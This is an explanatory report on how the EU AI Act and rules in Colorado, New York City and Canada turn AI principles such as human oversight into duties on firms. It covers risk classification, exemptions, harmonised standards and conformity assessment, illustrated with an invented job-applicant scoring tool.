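# How governments turn AI safety principles into requirements: risk assessment, human oversight, fairness and robustness in practice

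## From a principle to a duty on a firm

AI regulation consists of the laws, technical standards and official guidance that govern how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it began as ethical principles. In 2019 an expert group convened by the European Commission, the EU's executive, published seven principles for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, transparency and technical robustness. These had no legal force, but *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) finds them throughout the EU's AI Act of 2024. Some, such as transparency and human oversight, became explicit duties, while others were spread across provisions on governance, documentation and performance.

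A firm cannot follow a principle like "human oversight" until it knows which people must oversee which system, what powers they need, and which documents an inspector will want to see. Lawmakers, standards bodies and regulators supply these details in stages, and at each stage they make choices that the principle left open.

### The AI Act and the firms it binds

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The Act bans a few practices and leaves most software unregulated. In between are high-risk systems, which must meet the full set of safety requirements because of how they are used. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

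Most of the duties fall on two parties. The provider is the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work.

In an invented example, a software company sells a program that reads and scores job applications. An employer buys it, runs 10,000 applicants a year through it and invites 2,000 of them to interview. The employer's recruiters see the scores and make the final choice. The software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. If the employer had commissioned the tool from a contractor and put it into service under its own name, the employer would be both. The applicants are neither, but the European Commission's *Article 26*, which lists deployers' duties, requires the employer to tell them that it is using such a system on them.

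Articles 9 to 15 hold the requirements for high-risk systems. In outline, and largely as the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's own research centre, describes them, they are:

- Article 9, risk management: find, reduce and keep reviewing the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
- Article 10, data governance: use data of suitable quality and check it for unwanted bias.
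- Article 11, technical documentation: keep a file from which an authority can judge whether the system complies.
- Article 12, record-keeping: build the system so that it logs events as it runs.
- Article 13, transparency: tell the deployer how the system works, where it fails and how to read its output.
- Article 14, human oversight: build the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it.
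- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: reach a suitable level of each and hold it over the system's life.

None of these requirements binds anyone yet. They were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the think tank FPF (2026). The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety law already regulates. No authority has therefore enforced Article 14 against a firm yet. The steps described below are those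 the law sets out, and most are untried.

### Human oversight, followed to an inspection

As an ethical principle, human oversight means roughly that people keep meaningful control of a system and final responsibility for what it does. The statutory version, in the European Commission's *Article 14* as amended in 2026, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and specifies others for the deployer to carry out.

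Article 14 then lists what the overseers must be able to do. A recruiter overseeing the applicant-scoring tool must be able to understand its strengths and limits, notice when it isn't working properly, and interpret its scores correctly. The recruiter must also know about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must be free to ignore a score and invite a low-scoring applicant, and there must be a way to stop the tool safely. Article 26 requires the employer to assign this oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, but leaves the employer free to organise the work as it likes.

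Article 14 is much more definite than the principle, but it still leaves "effectively" open to interpretation. It sets no figure for how many of the tool's mistakes a recruiter should catch.

Technical standards are supposed to narrow that gap. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one gains a legal presumption that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. By October 2026 only a standard on quality management had come out, and the one on human oversight was still a draft. The oversight standard will probably not list approved measures either. The JRC doubted that anyone could prescribe oversight measures in advance for every kind of system, and wanted the standard to set out how a provider selects, implements and tests them.

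In the meantime, national regulators have started to fill in the detail. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to Article 14 that came out of a pilot scheme with firms. Its most concrete idea is a "forced error" mode, in which the tool produces wrong outputs on purpose to test whether the overseers notice. The provider builds the mode into the tool, and the deployer switches it on before launch, or later as a training exercise. AESIA confines the mode to test environments, since wrong outputs in live use would cause real mistakes.

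Suppose the employer runs 500 old applications through the tool in this mode and the tool gives 50 of them a badly wrong score. The recruiters correct 35 of these, a catch rate of 70%. If the tool makes the same kind of error in 2% of its live cases, that affects 200 applicants a year, and at the same catch rate 60 of them keep a wrong score. The true number could well be higher, because people tend to look harder when they know they are being tested. Neither Article 14 nor AESIA's guide sets a minimum catch rate, so the firms have to set their own.

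Many firms may never measure a catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of compliance tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Buscemi and colleagues' mapping of the Act is nearer the checklist end. They divide their checks into "controls", which cover procedures, safeguards and documents, and "tests", which measure how a system behaves. Five of their seven checks for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over or that the logs are tamper-evident. One of these controls covers whether operators are able to supervise the system, but an assessor could complete it without counting missed errors.

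Firms must also keep records of their compliance. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, which sets the contents of the technical documentation, requires the provider to include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, its testing procedures, test logs, and reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The law firm Hogan Lovells says this documentation must be kept for ten years. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. AESIA's guide suggests 32 documents for human oversight alone, 20 for the provider, 11 for the deployer and one for both.

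Oddly, that list includes a manual describing the forced-error mode but not the overseers' scores in it. Annex IV does not clearly require those scores, because it governs the provider's file and the deployer runs the exercise. The recruiters' 70% result, which is about the best evidence anyone has on whether oversight of this tool works, might be only in the employer's training records.

Before the tool goes on sale, the provider must show that it meets the requirements. Providers of recruitment software do this themselves through an internal procedure. Only certain other high-risk systems, including some biometric ones, go to an outside assessment body. National market surveillance authorities can investigate afterwards. The European Commission's *Article 74* entitles them to full access to the provider's documentation and its training and testing data sets, where they need it for their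 work. To get source code, an authority must give reasons, need the code to assess compliance, and have already found that tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents are not enough. Inspectors therefore mostly start from what the provider chose to measure and record.

### Process, performance and design requirements

Rules for firms come in three main types. A process requirement obliges a firm to carry out and document a procedure without specifying the result. A performance requirement sets a result, such as a maximum error rate, and leaves the method to the firm. A design requirement specifies a feature the product must have or a step its users must take. How a reader interprets Article 14 depends on which type they expect.

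The stop function in Article 14 is close to a design requirement. So is a special rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, which requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. Article 9 mostly prescribes a process. It requires the provider to reduce the risk remaining after protective measures to a level that "is judged to be acceptable", and to test the system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. The Act does not supply the thresholds. Articles 9 to 15 contain no figure like the one in a hypothetical performance requirement for the applicant-scoring tool that "overseers must catch 90% of wrong scores in a forced-error test".

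The standard account of why a legislature would write rules this way comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), a study of food safety, chemical accidents and pollution. It distinguishes three stages at which a regulator can step in. Process requirements (the paper's term is management-based regulation) apply to a firm's planning, design requirements to its actions, and performance requirements to the results.

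In their analysis, the best type of requirement depends on how much it costs the government to measure the outcome it cares about, how similar the firms are, and how stable their technology is. Where measurement is cheap, a performance requirement is workable and usually better than a design requirement, because each firm can look for its own cheapest way to comply. If the firms all run similar plants with similar equipment, the regulator can work out a good method once and impose it on everyone through a design requirement. When outcomes are hard to measure and firms also differ widely, performance and design requirements both become unattractive, and the case for a process requirement is strongest.

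Coglianese and Lazer assume that it generally costs a firm less than the government to find out how to prevent the harms the firm causes, and that this advantage grows as firms differ more from one another. But a firm has little reason to share what it learns, or to pay for the research at all unless a process requirement forces it to.

Meat inspection shows how a principle can become a duty on a firm. American inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require each plant to identify its own hazards, find the points in production where it could control them, set a limit for each point, monitor the limits and keep records. Inspectors could then read the records and take samples. Article 9 of the AI Act is structured in much the same way.

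Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the argument to AI, where they think both conditions for a process requirement hold. AI systems differ enormously in how they are built and used, they change quickly, and their possible harms are too varied for a regulator to list. Fixed rules can also fail to prevent the harm they address. For example, a ban on using race as an input will not stop a model from discriminating through postcodes, and may prevent the developer from checking whether it does. Coglianese and Crum allow exceptions for narrow tasks, such as braking in a car, where an AI-assisted brake can be held to the same test as any other.

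The applicant-scoring tool seems to fall on both sides of that line. A performance requirement on selection rates would be feasible, because anyone with the records can count how many men and how many women the employer invited. It is hard to check whether the tool picked the right 2,000 people, because the other 8,000 never do the job and nobody finds out how good they would have been.

Firms may respond to process requirements by doing the paperwork and changing nothing else. Coglianese and Lazer take this concern seriously, and one of their cases is a Massachusetts law that made firms write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to follow the plans. The record elsewhere is fairly encouraging. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower toxic air pollution in states with planning laws and less foodborne illness after the food safety rules came in, but they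 warn that such results are never guaranteed. This evidence comes from factories and food plants, where people could eventually count the emissions or illnesses. It is weaker support for a rule such as one on fundamental rights, where the count itself is disputed.

Hadfield and Clark (2026) raise a different objection in *Regulatory Markets*. They accept that legislatures struggle to turn law into technical requirements fast enough, but argue that relying heavily on industry for technical standards leaves decisions about values to people who are not accountable to voters. The same objection applies to a provider that sets its own threshold for acceptable risk.

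Other jurisdictions have struck the balance differently. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit and publish the ratios, but sets no ratio they must reach. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, but its legislature has since reopened it. Canadian federal departments must complete an impact assessment before they automate administrative decisions, and the score determines the safeguards. China's standards for public generative AI services include performance requirements, in the form of minimum pass rates on sampled questions. The United Nations vehicle regulations, which many countries use to approve new car models, include track tests for automated driving. California and New York have laws requiring large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to publish how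 they manage severe risks.

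## Deciding which systems are covered

Before any of these duties applies, someone has to establish that the law covers the system. The AI Act does this by listing uses. Colorado and New York City look at how much a system's output influences a decision, and Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire.

### The AI Act's list of uses

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers a system that is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under certain EU safety laws and needs an outside conformity assessment. Article 6(2) covers a system whose intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III. The annex has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area count, and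 only the Commission can add to them, under conditions set in the Act.

The Commission also had to publish guidelines on Article 6 by 2 February 2026 but missed the deadline, according to Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines* (2026). It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May and consulted on them until 23 July. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but inspectors will probably start from it.

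The applicant-scoring tool is an easy case. Annex III lists recruitment and selection, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The European Commission gives the example of a nearly identical product, which ranks candidates for recruiters who can override it, and classes it as high-risk. The recruiters' ability to override the tool doesn't change its class, because the class depends on what the tool is for. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so a provider can't leave the class by adding a human sign-off.

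Intended purpose is harder to determine for general-purpose software. Suppose an employer pastes 500 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best 50. The chatbot's provider may never have had hiring in mind. Under the European Commission's draft, the chatbot's intended purpose depends on everything the provider has published about it, including instructions, contracts and advertising. If those materials present the chatbot as good for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. A provider whose advertisements show the chatbot sorting CVs can't exclude recruitment just by forbidding it in the terms of service.

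If the provider has excluded recruitment clearly and everywhere, responsibility can move to the employer. Under Article 25, a firm that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. The employer could therefore need a risk management system and technical documentation for a model it did not build and can't inspect.

A list of uses also separates cases that look alike. Suppose two bakers apply for business loans, one as a sole trader and the other for a company he owns, and the lender's software checks both bakers' personal finances. Annex III covers software that evaluates the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning people rather than companies. On the European Commission's reading, the annex covers the check on the sole trader. It doesn't cover the check on the company owner, who may have just as much to lose, because the company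 is the main beneficiary of the loan.

The Act also exempts most high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. In the European Commission's draft, the cut-off is 2 August 2026, the original start date for the Annex III requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. For other systems, the exemption gives providers a reason to keep selling an old version.

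### Exemptions for minor tasks

Some software used in hiring does nothing more than book a meeting room. Article 6(3) lets a provider take an Annex III system out of the high-risk class if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, without changing the substance.
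- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files before a person assesses them.

The provider decides for itself whether a condition applies. It does not have to show separately that the risk is low, and the European Commission accepts that some risk may remain. But the Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, in light of the general idea that an exempt system does not materially influence the outcome.

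An AI system that profiles people within an Annex III use is always high-risk, whichever of the four conditions it meets. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. The applicant-scoring tool processes personal data to predict how well someone would do a job, so its provider cannot claim an exemption. Grouping people by age or height does not count as profiling if nobody draws conclusions from the groups.

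The override can apply to systems that seem harmless. One of the draft's examples is a tool that checks whether recruiters are departing from company policy. The tool could qualify for the exemption under the third condition, but in this example it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. That is profiling, so the exemption does not apply, even though the tool profiles recruiters rather than applicants.

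Most of the hard cases depend on whether the software evaluates people. The European Commission would exempt a tool that writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen. If the tool chooses the qualifications itself, it would be high-risk, because the qualifications affect who can get the job. The Commission would also exempt a tool that checks an applicant's bar membership against an official register, but not one that combines employment gaps, debts and online activity into a risk score, even if a caseworker formally reviews each file.

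The draft classifies two very similar recruitment tools differently. The first extracts information from CVs and organises it in a database that recruiters can search. The Commission exempts it, calling the task narrow and procedural but citing the clause on preparatory tasks. The second searches CV databases using criteria that recruiters enter, such as years of experience and technical skills, and returns a shortlist. The Commission classes it as high-risk.

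A provider could exploit this gap by removing the score from the applicant-scoring tool and selling what remains as a searchable database. Suppose a recruiter then filters 10,000 CVs for "five years' experience" and the software has misread the dates in 3% of them. Up to 300 applicants could be wrongly dropped or kept, and there is no score for anyone to question. The redesign is better in one respect, because the recruiter now chooses the criteria openly. But the applicants have lost the protection of Articles 9 to 15 against an error that can still keep them from getting an interview.

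Splitting a product into modules is less likely to avoid the requirements. If one module reads CVs, a second compares them with the job description and a third sorts the results, the European Commission treats the three as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision. It treats AI agents that pass work to each other the same way. A module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't contribute to the assessment.

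Before putting a system on the market, a provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasons, including why the system does no profiling. Under the draft, it must also register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the written assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the requirements. An employer buying a supposedly exempt hiring tool can look it up in the database, and the Commission encourages such checks.

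### How much the output influences the decision

A system's influence on a decision matters mainly for the exemptions in the AI Act, but in Colorado it determines whether the law applies at all. The state's new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 law that never came into operation, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. It covers automated technology used to "materially influence" decisions about jobs, housing, credit and several other things. Under *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), this means that the output is a "non-de minimis" (more than trifling) factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

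The law blog Byte Back (2026) points out that the definition does not mention the role of a human. It is therefore unclear whether a tool is covered when a recruiter sees its score but may ignore it. The law firm ZwillGen notes that Colorado has no general exclusion for decisions that a person reviews, but thinks an employer might still argue that a tool has no material influence if someone examines every output alongside the underlying information and uses their own judgement.

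Colorado's attorney general has the power to clarify the test. The office's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two versions for comment in August 2026. Both presume that a score has material influence if it concerns the individual, the decision-maker sees it before or while deciding (or someone uses it to screen what the decision-maker sees), and it is consistent with the outcome.

Suppose the recruiters open all 10,000 applications with the scores visible, and a score in the top 2,000 counts as a recommendation to invite. They invite 1,900 of those 2,000 applicants and 100 of the other 8,000. Their decisions match the scores for 1,900 invitations and 7,900 rejections, so the presumption applies to 9,800 of the 10,000 decisions. The 7,900 rejections matter most, because Colorado's rights to an explanation and to human review arise after an adverse outcome.

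The employer can rebut the presumption, but the two versions set different tests. Under the first, a factor is de minimis only if its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental. It does not become de minimis just because something else mattered more. A judgement the recruiter recorded before seeing the score would be good evidence. Under the second, a factor is de minimis if it was not "substantial". The employer could point to a recruiter who had the authority and knowledge to decide and who reviewed substantial other information that supported the result.

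If a recruiter reads each application properly, glances at the score and decides mainly on experience, the law would probably cover the tool under the first version but not under the second. The first seems better suited to the problem, because a recruiter who has already seen a low score may read the CV less generously, and neither the recruiter nor an inspector can easily tell afterwards whether that happened.

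Businesses object that the threshold is too low. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, contrasts it with California's rules, which apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An interim draft of 6 October kept a presumption of material influence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to narrow that presumption. The attorney general must adopt the act's compulsory rules by 1 January 2027, but rules on material influence are optional.

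New York City's law on hiring tools sets a higher threshold for coverage. It applies when an employer uses a score or similar output to "substantially assist or replace" its own discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed that phrase in its 2023 rules to cases where the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

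The careful recruiter who decides mainly on experience is therefore outside the New York law. But the law applies if the employer opens only the 3,000 highest-scoring applications, because the score is then the only thing anyone considers for the other 7,000, which is the first situation. Colorado's presumption would also cover those rejections, because the employer used the score to screen what the recruiters saw.

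Weight is also a poor measure of influence. The employer might weight experience at 40%, education at 30% and the tool's score at 30%, with each marked out of ten. The tool does not outweigh every other criterion, so the employer can argue that the law doesn't apply. But if nearly everyone gets between six and eight for experience and for education, those two criteria together can separate them by at most 1.4 points in the final mark. The tool's scores run from zero to ten and can separate them by 3 points, so the tool would decide most of the close cases and many others.

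An influence test takes into account how an employer actually uses the software, which a list of uses cannot do, but it means the same software can be regulated at one employer and unregulated at the next. It also gives employers a reason to document human review without doing much of it. An employer worried about the first version of Colorado's law could make recruiters click "yes" or "no" before the score appears. At five seconds per application, this would take about 14 hours for 10,000 applications, compared with 500 hours if recruiters read each one for three minutes. The records would look much the same unless the employer logged the time.

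Coverage under Colorado's statute also depends partly on how a system is described and used. The statute excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review, so removing the score helps there too. It also excludes a chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for these decisions and its usage policy prohibits them. The policy alone is not enough, but it helps a provider more than it would under the Commission's draft, where the product's overall presentation can override a disclaimer.

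### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, so it does not cover the private employer's tool. A department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, even if it automates only part of a decision. This account is based on the 2025 versions of the directive and its scoring guide.

Most of the questions add impact points. They cover the project, the algorithm, the data and the decision, including how long its effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. On other questions, the department earns mitigation points for measures such as consulting experts, testing data for bias and setting up an appeal process. If it earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, its impact score falls by 15%; otherwise the score stays the same. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum impact score,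 determines the level.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may decide |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | The system may decide |
| III | 51–75% | As for Level II | A person must decide |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | A person must decide |

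In an invented example, a department plans to automate decisions on a disability benefit, using a questionnaire simplified to 200 impact points. The system scores 112 points because claimants are vulnerable, a refusal can affect them for years and the system uses medical data. That is 56%, or Level III, so a person must make the final decision.

With 55 mitigation points, the department is just under 80% and stays at Level III. One more point brings it to 56 out of 70, exactly 80%, and lowers the impact score from 112 to 95.2. That is 47.6% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level II, where it may refuse the benefit without a person making the final decision. The extra point might have come from one more consultation, which would not shorten the time a wrongly refused claimant goes without money.

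Adding up points can also hide a severe harm. Suppose the questions about effects on the individual are worth 40 of the 200 points. A simple system with devastating effects could score all 40 but only 8 elsewhere, for a total of 24%, which would put it in Level I. A complicated system with mild effects could easily score higher.

The department fills in the questionnaire itself, so it can describe a refusal as reversible because an appeal exists, even if appeals take a year. It could also assess two halves of a process separately. The main check is that departments must publish the completed assessment, so outsiders can at least compare the answers with what the system does.

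## Who writes the technical detail

A provider that knows its system is high-risk still has to work out what Article 14 and the other requirements oblige it to build. EU legislators rarely settle such questions themselves. Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, they have limited many product safety laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards bodies, which are private organisations. The AI Act takes much the same approach to software that scores job applicants as other EU laws take to toys and lifts.

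### From the Commission's request to a legal presumption

The European Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, which lists the legal requirements it wants standards to cover. It sent its first request on AI to two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal. It replaced that request in 2025. The Commission's public answers on AI standards list ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

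CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who write the drafts in working groups. Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the Act and try to catch problems early, but they don't write the text or vote on it.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry. Anyone may comment, but only through a national standards body, and the national members vote on the draft. The working group then deals with the comments, and the members hold a formal vote on the revised text. If they approve it, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

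A published standard has no effect under the Act until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission first checks the text against the Act and its own request. If it is satisfied, it adopts a decision citing the standard, and from then on anyone who follows the standard gets the presumption of conformity. A member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

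The presumption shifts the burden of proof. Suppose the Commission cites a standard on human oversight that lets providers set their own minimum catch rate, and the provider of the applicant-scoring tool follows it and chooses 70%. An inspector who thinks 70% is too low would have to show that the tool falls short of Article 14 despite following the standard. If the provider had used its own method instead, it would have to justify the 70% itself.

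### EN 18286, the first standard to finish

Only one AI standard, EN 18286, has been through all of these steps. It describes the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run. Such a system consists of the written policies, procedures and responsibilities that keep a firm's products in line with the rules.

The Commission had considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which many firms already follow. It decided against this mainly because ISO-style management standards largely deal with risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act deals with harm to other people.

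The October 2025 draft, which the online standards shop iTeh reproduces in part, defines quality as compliance with all the duties the Act places on providers. It has chapters on management responsibility, staff competence, design, testing, data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. An annex on consulting affected people about their fundamental rights is guidance only. The draft defines effectiveness as how far a firm carries out its plans and gets the results it planned. A firm with modest plans can therefore be fully effective, which makes this almost purely a process requirement.

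The draft failed its enquiry, which closed at the end of January 2026. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which Europe's trade union confederation publishes for JTC 21, reports that the draft missed both approval thresholds, one based on the number of national members in favour and the other on their votes weighted by population. The draft also attracted 1,288 comments, and the working group planned a five-day meeting in London in March to go through the disputed ones. The formal vote closed on 11 June.

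On 30 July, CEN and CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that they had published the standard. The Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

A provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to comply with Article 17, but not with Articles 9 to 15. The provider of the applicant-scoring tool can therefore have a quality management system that fully meets the standard and still have no official standard to follow for human oversight, bias or accuracy.

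### The late drafts and the postponed law

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2025, their technical boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an exceptional package, meant to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would give final comments before the enquiry. If a draft passed its enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote.

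Skipping the vote saves months, but JTC 21 would then address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If EN 18286 had narrowly passed its enquiry and taken this route, JTC 21 would have left many of the 1,288 comments for a second edition while providers were already relying on the first.

As of October 2026, every requested standard except EN 18286 was still in development, according to the European Parliament's research service. The table combines the newsletter's account of February 2026 with Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July list from Luxembourg's standards portal. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

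| Standard | Subject | Article | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Sent to the Commission before enquiry, December 2025 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Due to go to the Commission by mid-June 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | 10 | Due to go to the Commission by mid-June 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Sent to the Commission before enquiry, early 2026 |
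| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | 12 | In enquiry until February 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Sent to the Commission before enquiry, early 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Sent to the Commission before enquiry, early 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision | 15 | In development |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language processing | 15 | Approved with comments, still in development |
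| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development |

The numbering has changed. In February, prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN 18229-2 covered accuracy and robustness. By July, the first draft had become three, prEN 18229-2 covered transparency, and Luxembourg's list of the main drafts included no general standard on accuracy and robustness.

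Lawmakers postponed the high-risk requirements partly because of these delays, but the human oversight standard may still not be ready by 2 December 2027, the new date for recruitment tools. EN 18286 took about eight and a half months to go from the end of its enquiry to citation. If the human oversight draft took as long, and its enquiry closed at the end of March 2027, the Commission would cite it in mid-December, about two weeks after the requirements began to apply. A draft that passed its enquiry and skipped the formal vote could be faster, but providers also need time to change their products after reading the final text.

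Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on how to apply the high-risk requirements. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it could issue guidance to make up for the missing standards. No such guidelines seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The Commission's draft guidelines from May cover only which systems are high-risk.

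### Self-assessment and outside assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, someone has to check it against the requirements. The Act calls this conformity assessment. In a self-assessment, the provider examines its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. In an outside assessment, a notified body (an organisation approved by a national authority) examines them instead, and can ask for further tests before it issues a certificate.

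Article 43 decides which systems need which:

- Systems in seven of the eight Annex III areas, including recruitment, education and credit, need only self-assessment.
- Providers of biometric systems can choose self-assessment if they have applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. If those don't exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, a notified body must do the assessment. For police and migration authorities, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.
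- AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that the product's own safety law requires, and the assessor checks the AI requirements at the same time.

Late standards therefore affect firms differently. If the requirements applied today, a provider of face-recognition software would have to pay for an outside assessment, because the Commission has cited no standard for Articles 9 to 15. The provider of the applicant-scoring tool would assess itself whether or not standards existed, but without them it would choose its own criteria for effective oversight.

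### Whether private bodies should make these choices

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees AI standards. Its complaint is one version of a wider argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission cites it.
2. Standards for the AI Act involve choices about values as well as engineering.
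3. Private bodies make those choices.
4. Industry dominates those bodies.
5. So commercial interests are writing part of EU law on fundamental rights, without the safeguards that apply to lawmaking.

The claim about legal status is the best supported. In *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 case about faulty building stone in Ireland, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, and the Commission accepts this.

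Providers don't have to use a harmonised standard, as defenders often point out, but a firm that shows compliance another way loses the presumption of conformity, and a biometrics firm also loses the option of assessing itself. Most providers will therefore probably follow the standard. The people they affect, such as a job applicant rejected because of a wrong score, have no say in that choice.

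Some of the standards involve value judgements. Choosing a format for log files is mostly engineering, but the draft on risk management covers how a provider decides that a risk to someone's fundamental rights is acceptable, and the draft on bias has to deal with measures of fairness that can conflict. In its written reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission defends industry's central role by arguing that turning law into technical specifications takes highly technical people, and that firms are the main users of the result. This is a good reason to involve engineers. They can estimate how many wrong scores recruiters will miss under a given design, but knowing that doesn't qualify anyone to decide how many missed errors applicants should have to accept.

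Drafters can avoid setting a threshold by leaving it to each provider, but then a single firm with a product to sell makes the decision.

The Commission's best answer is that it keeps control, because it writes the request, sends observers and can refuse to cite a standard. There is some evidence that it takes this seriously. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every AI draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, which industry already uses.

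But the Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the legal requirements. Under its checklist for reviewers, a standard should also not interpret the law and should leave no room for arbitrary choices. These two demands are hard to meet together, because the Act uses words such as "acceptable" for risk and "effectively" for oversight. To leave no room for choice, a committee has to give those words a more exact meaning, which is a kind of interpretation.

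A threat to refuse a standard is also hard to carry out when the law's start date is near and nothing else is ready. Under Article 41 the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as a standard. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it said it would reconsider if a finished standard proved inadequate.

### Who sits on the committee

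Corporate Europe Observatory says a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission answers with a spring 2025 survey of JTC 21, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

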